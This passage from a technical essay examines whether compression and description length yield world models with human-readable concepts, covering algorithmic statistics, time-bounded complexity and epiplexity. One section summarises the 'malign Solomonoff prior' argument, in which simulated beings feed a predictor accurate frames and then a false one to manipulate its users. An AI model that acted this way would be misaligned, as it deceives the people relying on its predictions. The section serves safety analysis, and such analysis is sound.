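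But atoms can form a computer. The search could find a starting arrangement of atoms that contains a computer running a different program for predicting the frames, along with a rule that reads the frames from the computer's output. This could be much shorter than the intended solution, which has to place every atom in the park. The intended solution would also reproduce the simulator's errors. Gravity hardly matters in chemistry, so a simulator might leave it out, and the oak's leaves would not fall. The program on the inner computer could include gravity and treat distant objects roughly.

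Given enough space, a simulator that can start from any arrangement of atoms is another universal machine. The best solution is therefore at most K(frames) + c bits long, where c covers the design of a computer made from the simulated atoms and the rule for reading it. c does not grow with the length of the recording, but the number of bits needed to correct the simulator's errors can. At one frame a second and ten bits of corrections per frame, a year of recording would need about 315 million bits of corrections.

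A search of such a model for diamonds would find only any carbon lattices in the computer's hardware. The program running on that computer might have a variable for diamonds, but knowing what the simulator's variables mean would not help anyone find that variable. Forbidding starting arrangements that contain computers would require a way to recognise every arrangement of atoms that computes.

### Languages that force parts to appear

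A much narrower language can prevent this. For example, a language for Game of Life grids that contain only still lifes could allow only descriptions made of prototypes. Each prototype has a width and a height, and contains either live cells or references to simpler prototypes and their positions. The last prototype is the whole grid. For a finite grid, one can in principle find the shortest such description by trying them all.

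The beehive is a common still life in Conway's Game of Life, with six live cells in a box four cells wide and three high. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a position takes about 20 bits, so listing the live cells of 200 beehives one by one takes about 24,000 bits. Describing the beehive once, as a prototype, takes 12 bits for its cells and perhaps 8 for its width and height, and each beehive then needs only a position. The total is about 4,020 bits, plus a little for the references. The shortest description would therefore have a separate entry for the beehive, which players had already named.

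The format gives this result because it can express only exact repetition. A beehive turned on its side needs a separate entry, and so does each of the four ways of attaching a tail to a beehive. The format cannot express "spaceship", which means any pattern that moves and returns to its original shape. In a world made of atoms, it would have entries for some repeated molecules but none for oaks, because no two oaks match atom for atom.

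Moving objects are also a problem for Ruthenis's procedure, which looks for information shared by a fixed set of variables. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* gives the example of the glider, a five-cell object that moves diagonally and so does not stay in any fixed set of cells. A dog does not even have a fixed number of cells. Ruthenis proposes searching for a transformation of the data that makes a known pattern visible, but has not yet formalised this. A general programming language can easily represent the glider by storing its shape and position, but it also allows programs that are not divided into parts.

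One could widen the format by replacing prototypes with functions. A function for oak leaves might return an average leaf when given no input, and more unusual leaves when given more bits. To stop a single function from generating the whole park, one could limit the length of each function but let it call simpler ones. The limit fails if one of the functions is an interpreter for a general programming language, because its input could then be an undivided program for the whole park. Limiting the inputs as well would exclude anything that is complicated and can't be broken up. Making every function too short to be an interpreter may not help, because several small functions could form one together.

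In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny works out by hand a grammar that falls between these extremes. His data are 1,000 two-word sentences, one for each pairing of ten verbs with 100 nouns, each listed with its meaning as an action and an object. All the meanings are literal except that of "kick bucket", where the action is "die" and there is no object. The initial grammar lists every sentence and its meaning, which takes 18,000 symbols. At each step, an algorithm either merges two classes of words or joins two classes into a sequence, choosing the change that shortens the description most. It stops when no such change makes the description shorter.

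The final grammar has fewer than 300 symbols. It contains one class of ordinary verbs, one of ordinary nouns, a general rule for their literal meanings, a separate rule for the idiom, and two rules for the literal uses of "kick" and "bucket". This resembles what a linguist would write, but the data already marked the actions and objects, and the format allowed little except classes and sequences.

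Zadrozny also shows that variations on the algorithm group the words differently. One grammar groups "kick" with the other verbs and makes "bucket" a special case, while another groups "bucket" with the other nouns and makes "kick" the special case. By his way of counting, both take 283 symbols, so even in this narrow format we cannot use description length to tell which grouping is right.

### Ruthenis's replies

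Ruthenis anticipates the worry that a compressor would invent a language people cannot read, and proposes measuring program length in one they can, such as Python. If some other language suits the world better, the compressor first has to define it in Python, and it will use the shortest definition. Ruthenis argues that this would be a chain of definitions, each simple given the ones before, rather than a neural network, because each of a network's many weights would add to the length. A reader could trace any term back to plain Python and then work forward, which Ruthenis compares to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

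This is a good reason to expect the definition to be short, but a weaker reason to expect it to be readable. Each instruction in the sign function is also simple, but it is hard to see what the instructions do together. Ruthenis adds that if people could eventually discover the better language themselves, they would reach it by steps that each made sense. But those steps need not appear in the shortest definition. For example, chemists came to understand burning partly through the idea of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and the shortest account of burning leaves it out.

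Against the claim that good world models are inherently messy, Ruthenis argues that people have such models and can read them. People can retrieve a concept such as "cat" and reason with it, but they also recognise faces and notice ungrammatical sentences without knowing how. Ruthenis accepts that people may have only intuitive access to parts of their own models, and considers a model as readable as one's own to be good enough. But a human mind is not the shortest program for anything, so it shows that a fairly accurate model can be fairly readable, but not whether the shortest one is.

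A reader of the agenda raised a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006, which implies that more capable computable predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis answers that a complex object can still be well organised, as with Wikipedia, where anyone can look up a page even though the whole is too large to hold in mind. This is a fair answer, since a description's length doesn't determine whether it separates into parts. But Wikipedia is not a shortest description of anything. Its editors organised it for readers, and an ordinary compressor can make its text several times smaller. Compression removes some of what helps people find their way around, such as headings and repeated explanations.

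No algorithm can find shortest descriptions in general, but Ruthenis argues that the world is not an arbitrary object and that a search could exploit its particular structure. This may well make a search practical. But a search designed to look for a hierarchy of parts could find one even if the shortest program had none, so its success would not support the claim about the shortest program.

Ruthenis expects some "annoying messiness" from code golf and hopes to reduce it with practical adjustments, including regularisation, a penalty that steers a search away from unwanted solutions. With a penalty for tangled code, the search would no longer be for the shortest program. This gives up the claim that compression is enough by itself, but leaves the more defensible claim that some program built from recognisable parts is almost as short as the shortest. If so, a small penalty would be enough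 to select it. In the camera example, a one-bit penalty would favour the description that includes the scene if there were ten photographs, but with two photographs the penalty would have to exceed 120 bits. For a real recording of a park, nobody can calculate how large the penalty would need to be, because that depends on the length of the shortest program.

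## Separating pattern from noise in a shortest description

Suppose an astronomer records the positions of the planets every night for years. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* divides the shortest description of such a record into a model, which contains the laws of gravity and the parameters of the observations, and a second part, which contains the measurement errors. If every shortest description divided this way, we could look for human concepts only in the model.

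In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi use the same example but put the parameters outside the model. Moving them may leave the total length unchanged, so we need another rule to decide what belongs in the model.

### The simplest model that leaves only noise

In the version that Kolmogorov proposed in the 1970s, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. The two-part code then consists of a description of S and the position of x within it, which takes log|S| bits. The set is a sufficient statistic if

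K(S) + log|S| = K(x)

up to a constant, so that the two-part description is as short as the best undivided one. The name comes from classical statistics. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where the number of heads is a sufficient statistic because the order of the tosses reveals nothing more about the bias.

If S is a sufficient statistic, x is a typical member of it, so no description picks x out of S more briefly than its position in the list. But typicality alone would allow models full of irrelevant detail. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider a random string x and the set of all strings of the same length except one, an unrelated random string y. x is typical of this set, but if the strings have 1,000 bits, specifying y takes another 1,000 bits. Describing x using this set therefore takes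 about 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, so the set is not a sufficient statistic.

A minimal sufficient statistic is one with the smallest K(S). Vitányi also allows models that are total functions, meaning programs that stop and give an output for every input. The sophistication of x is the length of the simplest such model:

soph(x) = min { K(f) : f(d) = x for some d, and K(f) + length(d) = K(x) },

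again up to a constant. A typical sequence of fair coin tosses has a sophistication of about zero. At the other extreme, Vitányi proves that for every n some string of n bits has a sophistication above n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. Almost all the information in such a string belongs to the model.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows what a more complex model gains:

h_x(k) = min { log|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ k }.

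For a typical sequence from the earlier coin example, with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, h_x(k) drops from 1,000 to about 464 once k reaches the 10 bits needed to state the number of heads, ignoring constants. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in specifying the sequence. The minimal sufficient statistic is the model at the point where k + h_x(k) first reaches K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every curve shape allowed by a few obvious constraints is the curve of some string.

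### When the model is an interpreter

Vitányi requires models to be total functions, which halt on every input, because otherwise the universal machine itself would be a model. The laws of gravity, the parameters and the errors could then all go into its input, and every string would have a sophistication of about zero. Vereshchagin and Shen point out the same problem for sets. If a program could define a set by printing its members without ever indicating that the list was complete, the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x) would be a good model of every x.

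Requiring models to be total, meaning that they halt on every input, rules out a universal machine, because some programs never stop. Under this requirement, Vitányi shows that the minimal model contains the same amount of information, up to a term of about log n, whether the models are finite sets, computable probability distributions or total functions. He takes this as evidence that the division between pattern and noise is not an arbitrary product of the model class.

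But an interpreter with a time limit is total. Let f run its input as a program for at most t steps and print 0 if the program has not finished. If the shortest program for the planetary record finishes in time, f produces the record from that program. A huge t can have a tiny description, such as 10^(10^100). Suppose the laws take 2,000 bits, the parameters 500 and the errors a million:

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits outside it |
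|---|---|---|
| Laws and parameters | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Laws only | 2,000 | 1,000,500 |
| Interpreter with a time limit | K(t) plus a constant | 1,002,500 |

The totals differ only by the few bits that describe the interpreter and its time limit. If these descriptions are short enough, the difference is within the theory's logarithmic margin of error. Preferring the simplest model therefore moves the parameters, and then the laws, out of the model. The law of gravity, for example, stays in the description but ends up in the part that was supposed to contain only noise.

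Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that this happens for almost all strings. His argument uses the halting sequence H, an infinite list that records for each program whether it ever stops. The quantity I(x;H) = K(x) − K(x|H) is the number of bits that access to H would save in describing x. Up to logarithmic terms, the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic is at most

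K(K(x)) + I(x;H).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the length of the shortest program, which is only 20 or 30 for a program of a million bits. Epstein notes that a longer proof removes this term. If I(x;H) is also small, k + h_x(k) falls to K(x) almost immediately and stays there. Epstein calls such a structure function flat.

Strings with a large I(x;H) exist, but chance almost never produces them. Vereshchagin and Shen show that, for any fixed string u, a randomised program prints something with d bits of information about u with probability at most about 2^(−d). The constant hidden in this bound depends on the program, so the result is most useful for short programs. The bound applies to the planetary record if a short randomised program can simulate the planets and the errors. Epstein relies on a broader assumption, Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which implies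 that nobody can find a string with much halting information anywhere in the physical world. If the postulate is true, the unrestricted structure function cannot distinguish good models of physical data from bad ones. Epstein compares the class of all finite sets to an unfalsifiable theory, because it fits every ordinary string.

### Models that record which programs stop

The remaining strings have complex minimal models, but these models don't contain the kind of pattern we would hope for. Vereshchagin and Shen construct such a string by considering all sets that are both small and simple. If the limits on size and complexity are low enough, these sets can't cover every string of n bits, and they take the first string that isn't covered. Finding it requires knowing which of the programs that might describe a set eventually halt, so the string contains information about halting.

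A general construction gives models for any string x. It runs all programs in parallel and lists the strings of complexity at most m in the order in which they appear. It then writes the length of the list as a sum of distinct powers of two and cuts the list into blocks of those sizes, largest first. A list of 13 strings would have blocks of 8, 4 and 1. Vereshchagin and Shen call the block that contains x a standard description of x. If the block has 2^j strings, specifying it takes about m − j bits and giving the position of x within it takes j bits, so the total is about m.

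They prove two results about these blocks, both up to logarithmic terms. First, for any model of x, some standard description is at least as good and is easy to compute from that model. Second, a standard description of complexity i contains the same information as the number of strings with complexity at most i. Anyone who knew that number could work out which programs of up to about i bits ever stop.

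These results matter most when the structure function falls steeply just before the minimal sufficient statistic. All minimal sufficient statistics then contain the same information, which must be information about halting. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of restoring an old recording covered in dust and scratches. They write that it "looks like a failure" that two different recordings could yield the same model, when the minimal sufficient statistic would ideally consist of the original sound and the general character of the noise.

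Without a steep fall, equally good models can have nothing in common. For a random string, the set of all strings that share its left half and the set of all strings that share its right half are both sufficient statistics and are equally complex, but the two halves are unrelated.

Bauwens (2018), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, examines what happens when the error terms are constants instead of logarithms. His programs receive the length of the data x as an input that doesn't count toward program length. He gives each n-bit program weight 2^(−n) and defines k as the smallest number such that a program for x within a constant number of bits of the shortest has finished by the time all but 2^(−k) of the weight of halting programs has finished. He proves that the minimal sufficient statistic, given k, determines which programs shorter than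 about k bits halt, so it must be at least k − 2 log k bits long, up to a constant.

The minimal sufficient statistic can also contain information that isn't about halting. Bauwens shows that for infinitely many strings it exceeds k by a fixed fraction of the string's length, although the string has at most about k bits of information about halting. This extra information depends on the strict error terms, so it need not be a meaningful pattern. Bauwens also defines a "weak" sufficient statistic, whose total length may exceed K(x) by an amount that grows more slowly than any repeated logarithm of the string's length. The minimal weak sufficient statistic has no such extra information and is equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence.

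### Restricting the models

Gács and colleagues say their results are so general that further work on the theory must aim to restrict the class of models. One family that Vereshchagin and Shen study is Hamming balls. A Hamming ball contains every string that differs from a central string in at most r bits. Suppose a picture of 1,000 pixels shows regular stripes, but a faulty camera has flipped 50 of the pixels. The ball of radius 50 centred on the original picture has about 2^282 members, so specifying the flipped pixels takes about 282 bits. Describing the stripes and the radius takes perhaps 30 more. Every model in this family is a picture with a radius, so none can serve as an interpreter that would let the stripes be described in the data part instead.

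For the planets, a similar family could have one set for each choice of orbits and error size, containing every table of positions that fits those orbits to within that error. The best model would then specify the orbits. But a person would have written the law of gravity into the definition of the family. If the family instead allowed only circles moving on circles, as in Ptolemy's astronomy, the best model would be a list of circles. Shortness alone does not identify meaningful structure, and if we restrict which models are allowed, the concepts in the result come partly from the restriction.

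A restricted family can also miss real patterns. Vereshchagin and Shen take a simple set E of strings, spread out so that no ball of a certain radius contains more than n of them. For a random member of E, the set E is an excellent model. A ball of that radius is a poor one. Given a ball containing the string, about log n more bits are enough to pick the string out, so describing the ball takes almost as many bits as describing the string. Specifying the string's position within the ball then adds many more bits, making the loss proportional to n.

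Epstein doubts that restricted families solve the problem. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the structure functions of these families can take any allowed shape, to within about √(n log n) bits, but their proof uses halting information to construct each string, so the result may not apply to strings found in nature. The example of E is less open to this objection, because a random choice from a simple set almost never has much halting information, yet the restricted structure function is far from flat for most members of E.

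### Strong models

Vereshchagin and Shen describe another repair, which allows any finite set as a model but requires a simpler relation between the data and the model. A model of x is strong if a short total program, one that halts on every input, computes it from x. Up to logarithmic terms, this means that the model is one class in a simple scheme for sorting strings into classes. Sorting coin sequences by their number of heads is such a scheme, but sorting strings by their block in the list of low-complexity strings generally is not, because a program that runs until a string appears on the list might never halt.

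In some cases this distinguishes a pattern from information about halting. Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem by Alexey Milovanov about a string of 4k bits. Its first half has complexity k but no good model much simpler than itself, and its second half is random. The set of all strings with the same first half is a strong model with the best possible parameters. If the program that lists the strings is simple, no standard description with roughly the same parameters is strong. They also prove that if a minimal sufficient statistic is strong, a short total program can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. Someone who has removed only some of the noise can therefore remove the rest without going back to the original data.

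Some strings have no good strong models. Vereshchagin and Shen construct strings of n bits for which every strong model misses the best parameters by about n/3 bits. Random sampling can produce such "strange" strings with high probability, but only from a set that takes about n/3 bits to describe.

The limitation is more serious for ordinary data. Every model with a short description is strong, because a short program can ignore x and print the model. One such model is the set of everything that programs of up to m bits print within t steps, provided m and t have short descriptions. This set is the set version of the interpreter with a time limit. Requiring models to be strong can therefore remove halting information from the models of exceptional strings, but it doesn't restore the law of gravity to the model of the planetary record.

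### From single strings to practical MDL

The halting results do not apply directly to practical MDL, because it uses narrow families of models with computable code lengths. Vitányi notes that common statistical families also contain no universal model. So in Epstein's example of Markov chains, the chain's probabilities cannot move into the data part as the laws of gravity did.

However, such a family can miss a very simple pattern. If one writes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary as a single string, every block of digits of a given length is equally common in the long run. A Markov chain therefore needs about one bit per digit to encode the string, although a very short program prints all of it. The interpreter problem also returns if the family is broad enough. A search over all Python programs that stop within a generous time limit would include a Python interpreter with a slightly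 shorter limit. The line between model and data would then be a poor guide to where the concepts are, so one would have to examine the whole program.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for any data and any limit on the model's complexity, minimising the total description length selects a model that fits the data as well as any model within the limit, up to logarithmic terms. This is true for every string, not just with high probability. Vereshchagin and Shen extend the result to restricted families of models, such as Hamming balls, provided that a program can list the family, the family includes the set of all n-bit strings, and its larger sets can be covered efficiently by smaller ones. The theorems are stated in terms of K, however, and practical codes give only upper bounds on K. Even knowing K(x) would not be enough to calculate the sophistication of x, which is how much of its description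 belongs in the model. Vitányi cites a proof that no algorithm given x and K(x) can always approximate the sophistication to within n/(10 log n) bits, which is about 5,000 bits for a string of a million.

The logarithmic error terms matter more for small concepts than for large ones. Stating the number of heads in n tosses takes about log n bits, so a theory with errors of that size can't be used to determine whether the model includes the count. Gács and colleagues warn that for very regular data these errors can outweigh everything else. The oak prototype in the earlier example took 50,000 bits. For a recording of ten billion bits, log n is about 33, so an error of that order would hide the oak only if the constant multiplying it were above 1,500.

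## Programs that are short but take long to run

A program that predicts the park camera's frames might contain no oak prototype, because it could compute the oak from the laws of physics. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a simulation that starts at the Big Bang is not penalized for computing the 14 billion years before the first frame. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs universes on a big computer and has no reason to hurry. If running time is ignored, the shortest program for somebody's observations may be such a simulation.

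### Laws, a starting state and an observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides such a program into two parts. One part, q, prints the whole history of the universe. The other, s, reads one observer's data out of that history. Hutter uses a video camera as his example of an observer. Among the pairs that reproduce every observation so far, he selects the one with the smallest

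length(q) + length(s).

The length of q covers the laws and the starting state, and the length of s covers the observer's location and senses.

Hutter estimates that a C program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and guesses that the shortest program might need only a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The oak prototype in the earlier example took 50,000 bits, so a program for known physics might be shorter than a prototype of one kind of tree. He calls these numbers quick guesses and, for simplicity, treats the two theories together as complete, although physicists have not unified them.

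He gives no separate figure for the starting state. It would be short if the early universe was almost uniform, but the program has to list any irregularities that the laws do not explain. Chance events after the start add more. If the laws are probabilistic, the total becomes

length(Q) + length(S) + log₂(1/P(o)),

where Q and S are the probabilistic versions of q and s, and P(o) is the probability they give to the observations o. P(o) adds up all the histories that would produce the same frames, so a random event in a distant galaxy costs nothing unless it affects a frame. The chance events that decided where an acorn took root do cost bits, because the camera sees the result. Hutter expects the last term to be huge. It would vanish if the apparent randomness came from a short pseudorandom generator, which Schmidhuber considers possible.

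To locate the observer, Hutter numbers all the stars that have ever existed in order of their creation. Picking the Sun from this list takes about 75 bits, picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33. But these 111 bits are enough only if s can already recognise stars, planets and people. Hutter suggests giving coordinates instead. A position in the observable universe to the nearest millimetre and a time to the nearest millisecond take under 400 bits, which is probably fewer than it takes to define a star in terms of particles. The program s must also track the camera as the Earth moves and convert the light that reaches it into pixels.

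The length of s has to be counted because otherwise a tiny program that prints the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary would pass as a short explanation of any recording. It eventually prints every possible recording, but specifying where the park recording occurs takes about as many bits as the recording itself. Schmidhuber points out that a program that runs every computable universe is likewise much shorter than a program for almost any single one. Hutter shows that locating our universe among them requires specifying its program, so the total length is slightly greater than that of a program that runs only our universe.

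### An oak in the state but not in the code

No line of such a program mentions an oak. The laws describe particles and fields, and Hutter notes that everything else, including chemistry, is emergent. The oak exists only in the state that the program computes, as an arrangement of particles at a certain place and time. The program s needs no information about which particles are wood, because it only reads the light that arrives at the camera. Similarly, Schmidhuber says that life would appear in some universes without the Great Programmer having to recognise it. If the laws are probabilistic, the program assigns weights to many histories, and only some of them contain the oak.

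This program has no named part for the oak, so it fails the strictest standard for using a concept. Whether it meets a looser standard depends on the length of the shortest translation from particles to oaks.

A human concept is most likely to appear in s, where it might make the observer easier to track. Suppose the camera is on a robot that wanders around the park for a year. Describing its path at even one bit per second takes 31.5 million bits. A rule that keeps reading from the same lump of matter might take a few thousand bits, and it would contain something close to the concept of a solid object. But the program would apply this rule only to the robot and still have no rule for oaks.

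### Programs that contain other predictors

A simulated universe could also contain beings who make their own predictions. Paul Christiano used this possibility to argue that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that some of the programs it gives weight to may contain beings who try to manipulate whoever relies on its predictions. Mark Xu (2020) presents the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Programs for lawful universes, such as the Game of Life, can be very short, and Xu thinks that agents with preferences probably arise in some of these universes. Given unlimited time, these agents could work out that somebody in another universe makes decisions using the Solomonoff prior, and they might want to influence those decisions.

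To do so, the beings would choose a place in their own universe that takes few bits to specify, simulate the park, and write the camera's frames at that place. A program that runs their universe and reads from that place would fit all the observations so far. The beings could write correct frames for years, then a false one when it served their purposes.

For this to matter, the beings' program must be about as short as the intended one, or shorter. The intended program has to locate a camera that happens to be in a park, while the beings can choose a place that is easy to specify. But they may want to influence many different predictors, so their program also has to specify which recording to read. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose both sets of laws take 16,000 bits, locating and reading the camera takes 1,400, and the beings' program needs 200 bits for the place and 700 to pick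 out the recording. Their program is then 500 bits shorter and gets 2^500 times as much weight. If picking out the recording took 1,500 bits instead, the intended program would be 300 bits shorter.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument partial support. He observes that Solomonoff induction has no bias towards explanations in which somebody is computing its predictions in our universe, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. He thinks this mistake might make the prior open to attack, but he has many reservations. A commenter on the post predicts that the argument will fail once somebody tries to formalise it, and adds that exact Solomonoff induction can't run in our universe. Any approximation that people could build may or may not have the same problem. The simulated beings can't compute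 the prior exactly either, so they would have to estimate how much weight their own program receives.

If the argument works, someone reading the shortest predictor would find the laws of an unfamiliar universe. Beings who evolved in that universe might have the concept of an oak, because they had studied the park to predict it. This would resemble the chemistry simulator described earlier, whose atoms formed a computer, except that this computer would have evolved from a simple start.

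### Putting a price on time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, builds a prior on the same idea. He runs all programs in phases, and in phase i each program of l bits, up to a length of i, gets 2^(i−l) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight. The speed prior of x is

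S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) S_i(x),

where S_i(x) adds up 2^(−length(p)) over the programs that print x in phase i. It follows that a program of l bits that needs t steps contributes an amount proportional to 2^(−2l)/t. Length counts twice, because a longer program is both less likely to be picked and slower to get its turn.

Suppose a simulation of the universe takes 10^120 steps and a rough model of the park takes 10^20. Their running times add 399 and 66 bits to Kt, so the simulation has the lower Kt if its program is more than 333 bits shorter. Under the speed prior, it needs to be only about 167 bits shorter. Schmidhuber proves that as the recording grows, programs whose running time grows faster than that of some known program lose all their weight. But the simulation and the rough model may both need a constant number of steps per frame. Then the theorem does not exclude the simulation, however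 many steps per frame it needs.

Quantum physics could change this result. The known general methods for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. The logarithm of that time would grow in proportion to the number of particles, so a simulation of the whole universe would have a very high Kt. A Game of Life universe does not have this problem. If reasoners could evolve there and finish their predictions within 10^120 steps, the running time would add at most 399 bits to Kt.

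Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures running time separately from length. The depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to run. A more robust version also considers programs that are nearly the shortest, because a few extra bits can sometimes save an enormous amount of time. A string of zeros is shallow, and so is a series of coin tosses, since the shortest program for the tosses mostly copies them out. The park recording would be very deep if every program close to the shortest had to compute the history of the universe. A strict time limit rules out such programs, and the shortest remaining program may be much longer.

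### Why a limited predictor uses averages

Suppose an insulated box has two one-litre compartments, each containing 2.5 × 10^22 molecules of air. The air in one is at 20°C and the air in the other is at 40°C. We remove the wall between them and want to predict what a thermometer will read once the air has mixed.

| | Following every molecule | Using temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed at the start | 3 × 10^23 | 2 |
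| Work for one second of air | about 10^32 collisions | none |
| Prediction | 30°C | 30°C |

Describing each molecule takes six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A computer that handled 10^18 collisions a second would take millions of years to simulate one second. The other method just averages 20 and 40. Chance differences between molecules change the average energy in half the box by less than one part in 10^11, so tracking individual molecules would not noticeably improve the prediction. Schmidhuber similarly observes that physicists can predict the pressure in a gas container but not the exact positions of the particles.

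More generally, a predictor with M bits of memory has at most 2^M internal states. If the world can be in more states than that, the predictor has to treat some different situations as the same. It loses least by merging situations that lead to nearly the same future observations. Arrangements of molecules with the same total energy and volume usually give the same later thermometer readings, so the predictor can replace them with one temperature. (Temperature may also be a natural latent, which would be a separate reason to expect it.)

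Making a program faster can also make it longer. One set of physical laws covers gases, leaves and people walking, but a predictor that doesn't have time to simulate those laws may need a separate rule for each. This is a reason to expect the code of a time-limited program to contain concepts that would appear only in the state of an unlimited one. However, some systems may have no averages that help predict them, and then a time-limited predictor can only treat the outcome as random.

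### Structure for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a definition. Let X be random data, usually a whole dataset, and let T be a limit on running time. Among programs that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within that limit, let P* be the one that minimises

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over possible values of X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy. This is a two-part code with a time limit, and epiplexity is the length of its model part.

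The definition avoids a problem with the interpreter in the earlier planetary example, which could have the laws of gravity built in. It is easy to generate samples by running an interpreter on random inputs. But calculating the probability of x generally takes too long, because it requires finding every input that prints x and adding up their probabilities.

The definition also separates structure from apparent randomness. A cryptographic generator can stretch a short random seed into a million bits that look random to anyone without the seed. These bits have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program containing the generator and the seed can reproduce them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, such output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. They also prove that the epiplexity of some data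 grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but the evidence for larger amounts comes only from experiments.

In one experiment, language models were trained on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 gives a repeating pattern, which the models quickly learned to predict, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 gives chaotic patterns, and the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide. The models kept improving on it, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short, so their length does not determine how much structure a limited learner can find.

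Another experiment with rule 54 compared two models that predicted many steps ahead. One predicted the final row directly, and the other worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and both epiplexity and total description length fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably learned the simple rule and was running it. They interpret the direct model's extra length as knowledge of moving patterns and their collisions.

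This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that limited computation favours higher-level concepts. But the description lengths do not show whether the direct model represented the patterns that people pick out. The estimates also come from neural networks, because nobody can search all programs within the time limit. A shorter program might use other variables.

Finzi and colleagues consider the step-by-step result unusual. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure unless the computing budget is extraordinarily large. They accept that simulating basic physics might give a much shorter program, but think no physically possible observer could run it.

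*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets. A risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but if the model already has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices given that code can fall sharply. This should happen only if the model has enough compute to run the code or can find a shortcut. Giving the park predictor the laws of physics would not remove its need for the concept of an oak, because it could not simulate every particle.

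### Human limits and machine limits

People, like the machine, have limited time and memory. Limited memory forces both to treat some different situations as the same, but which ones depends on what each observes and how much each can compute. Their shared limits therefore don't show that they would arrive at the same variables.

A person watching the park sees three broad bands of colour and misses very fast movements. A machine with an infrared camera that takes 10,000 frames a second might group leaves by temperature and by how they vibrate. Its later recordings of two leaves that look the same to a person would then differ, so treating them as the same would make its predictions worse.

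A time limit can also favour different variables for the same observations. Some weather models represent temperature across the globe as a sum of waves, because this makes parts of the calculation faster. The strength of one wave does not correspond to the weather in any particular town. The translation from waves to local temperatures is short here, because adding up the waves gives the temperature anywhere, but a time limit alone does not guarantee a short translation.

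The order of the data also affects how much structure a computationally limited learner acquires from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of the same chess games, with either the moves followed by the final board or the final board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and models trained in that order had higher epiplexity. After further training, they were about as good at chess puzzles as the other models but much better at judging which side was ahead. With little computing power, the difference in epiplexity disappeared, probably because both sets of models learned only surface statistics.

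Concepts are most likely to match when the same variable works best across a very wide range of budgets, as temperature does in the mixed box. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer would both use temperature, because replacing two numbers with a billion would barely improve the prediction. There may be no such range for an oak. A predictor with a larger budget could forecast the shadow better by following each branch, and better still by following each leaf. It might keep a variable for the whole oak and add variables for its branches, or it might drop that variable and use patches of foliage that move together in the wind. These two programs could have the same epiplexity, because epiplexity measures only program length.

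## Whether an accurate model of rich data can be short

A predictor without enough time to simulate physics may need separate rules for gases, leaves and people walking. To predict an encyclopedia, a rainforest or a city, it may need very many such rules, and facts that don't follow from any rule. An accurate model of such data might therefore be too long for anyone to read, even if compression favours human concepts.

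Part of the model's length comes from specific facts, such as names, dates and historical accidents. Suppose a register lists the birth dates of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each date is one of about 36,500 days and takes about 15 bits, so the register takes about 15 million bits, or nearly two megabytes. By the counting argument, almost no register of this kind has a much shorter description.

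Rich data also contain many weak regularities. Articles about battles tend to mention rivers, and some surnames are more common in some counties than in others. Each one improves predictions only slightly, but a model that leaves out thousands of them is noticeably less accurate. Others have no name. For example, an author's sentences might follow a rhythm that a program can measure but no reader has noticed.

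Only the unnamed regularities would require a reader to learn new concepts. The register is long because there are many people, but anyone can understand each line. A full simulation of physics would need no separate rules for the regularities, named or not, but it would still have to record the chance events that produced the particulars.

### When a rule is worth its length

Under MDL, a rule that takes 50 bits to state belongs in the model if it saves more than 50 bits in encoding the data. Doubling the probability of the word that actually comes next saves one bit (He 2026, *tufazip*). Suppose a rule does this in a situation that arises once every 100,000 words. In a text of a million words it saves 10 bits, so the shortest description leaves it out, even though the rule is as true there as in a longer text. It breaks even at five million words, and in a billion words it saves 10,000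 bits.

The same calculation applies to individual facts. Storing a birth date in the model takes 15 bits, as does spelling it out each time it appears in the text, so storing it saves bits only if it appears more than once.
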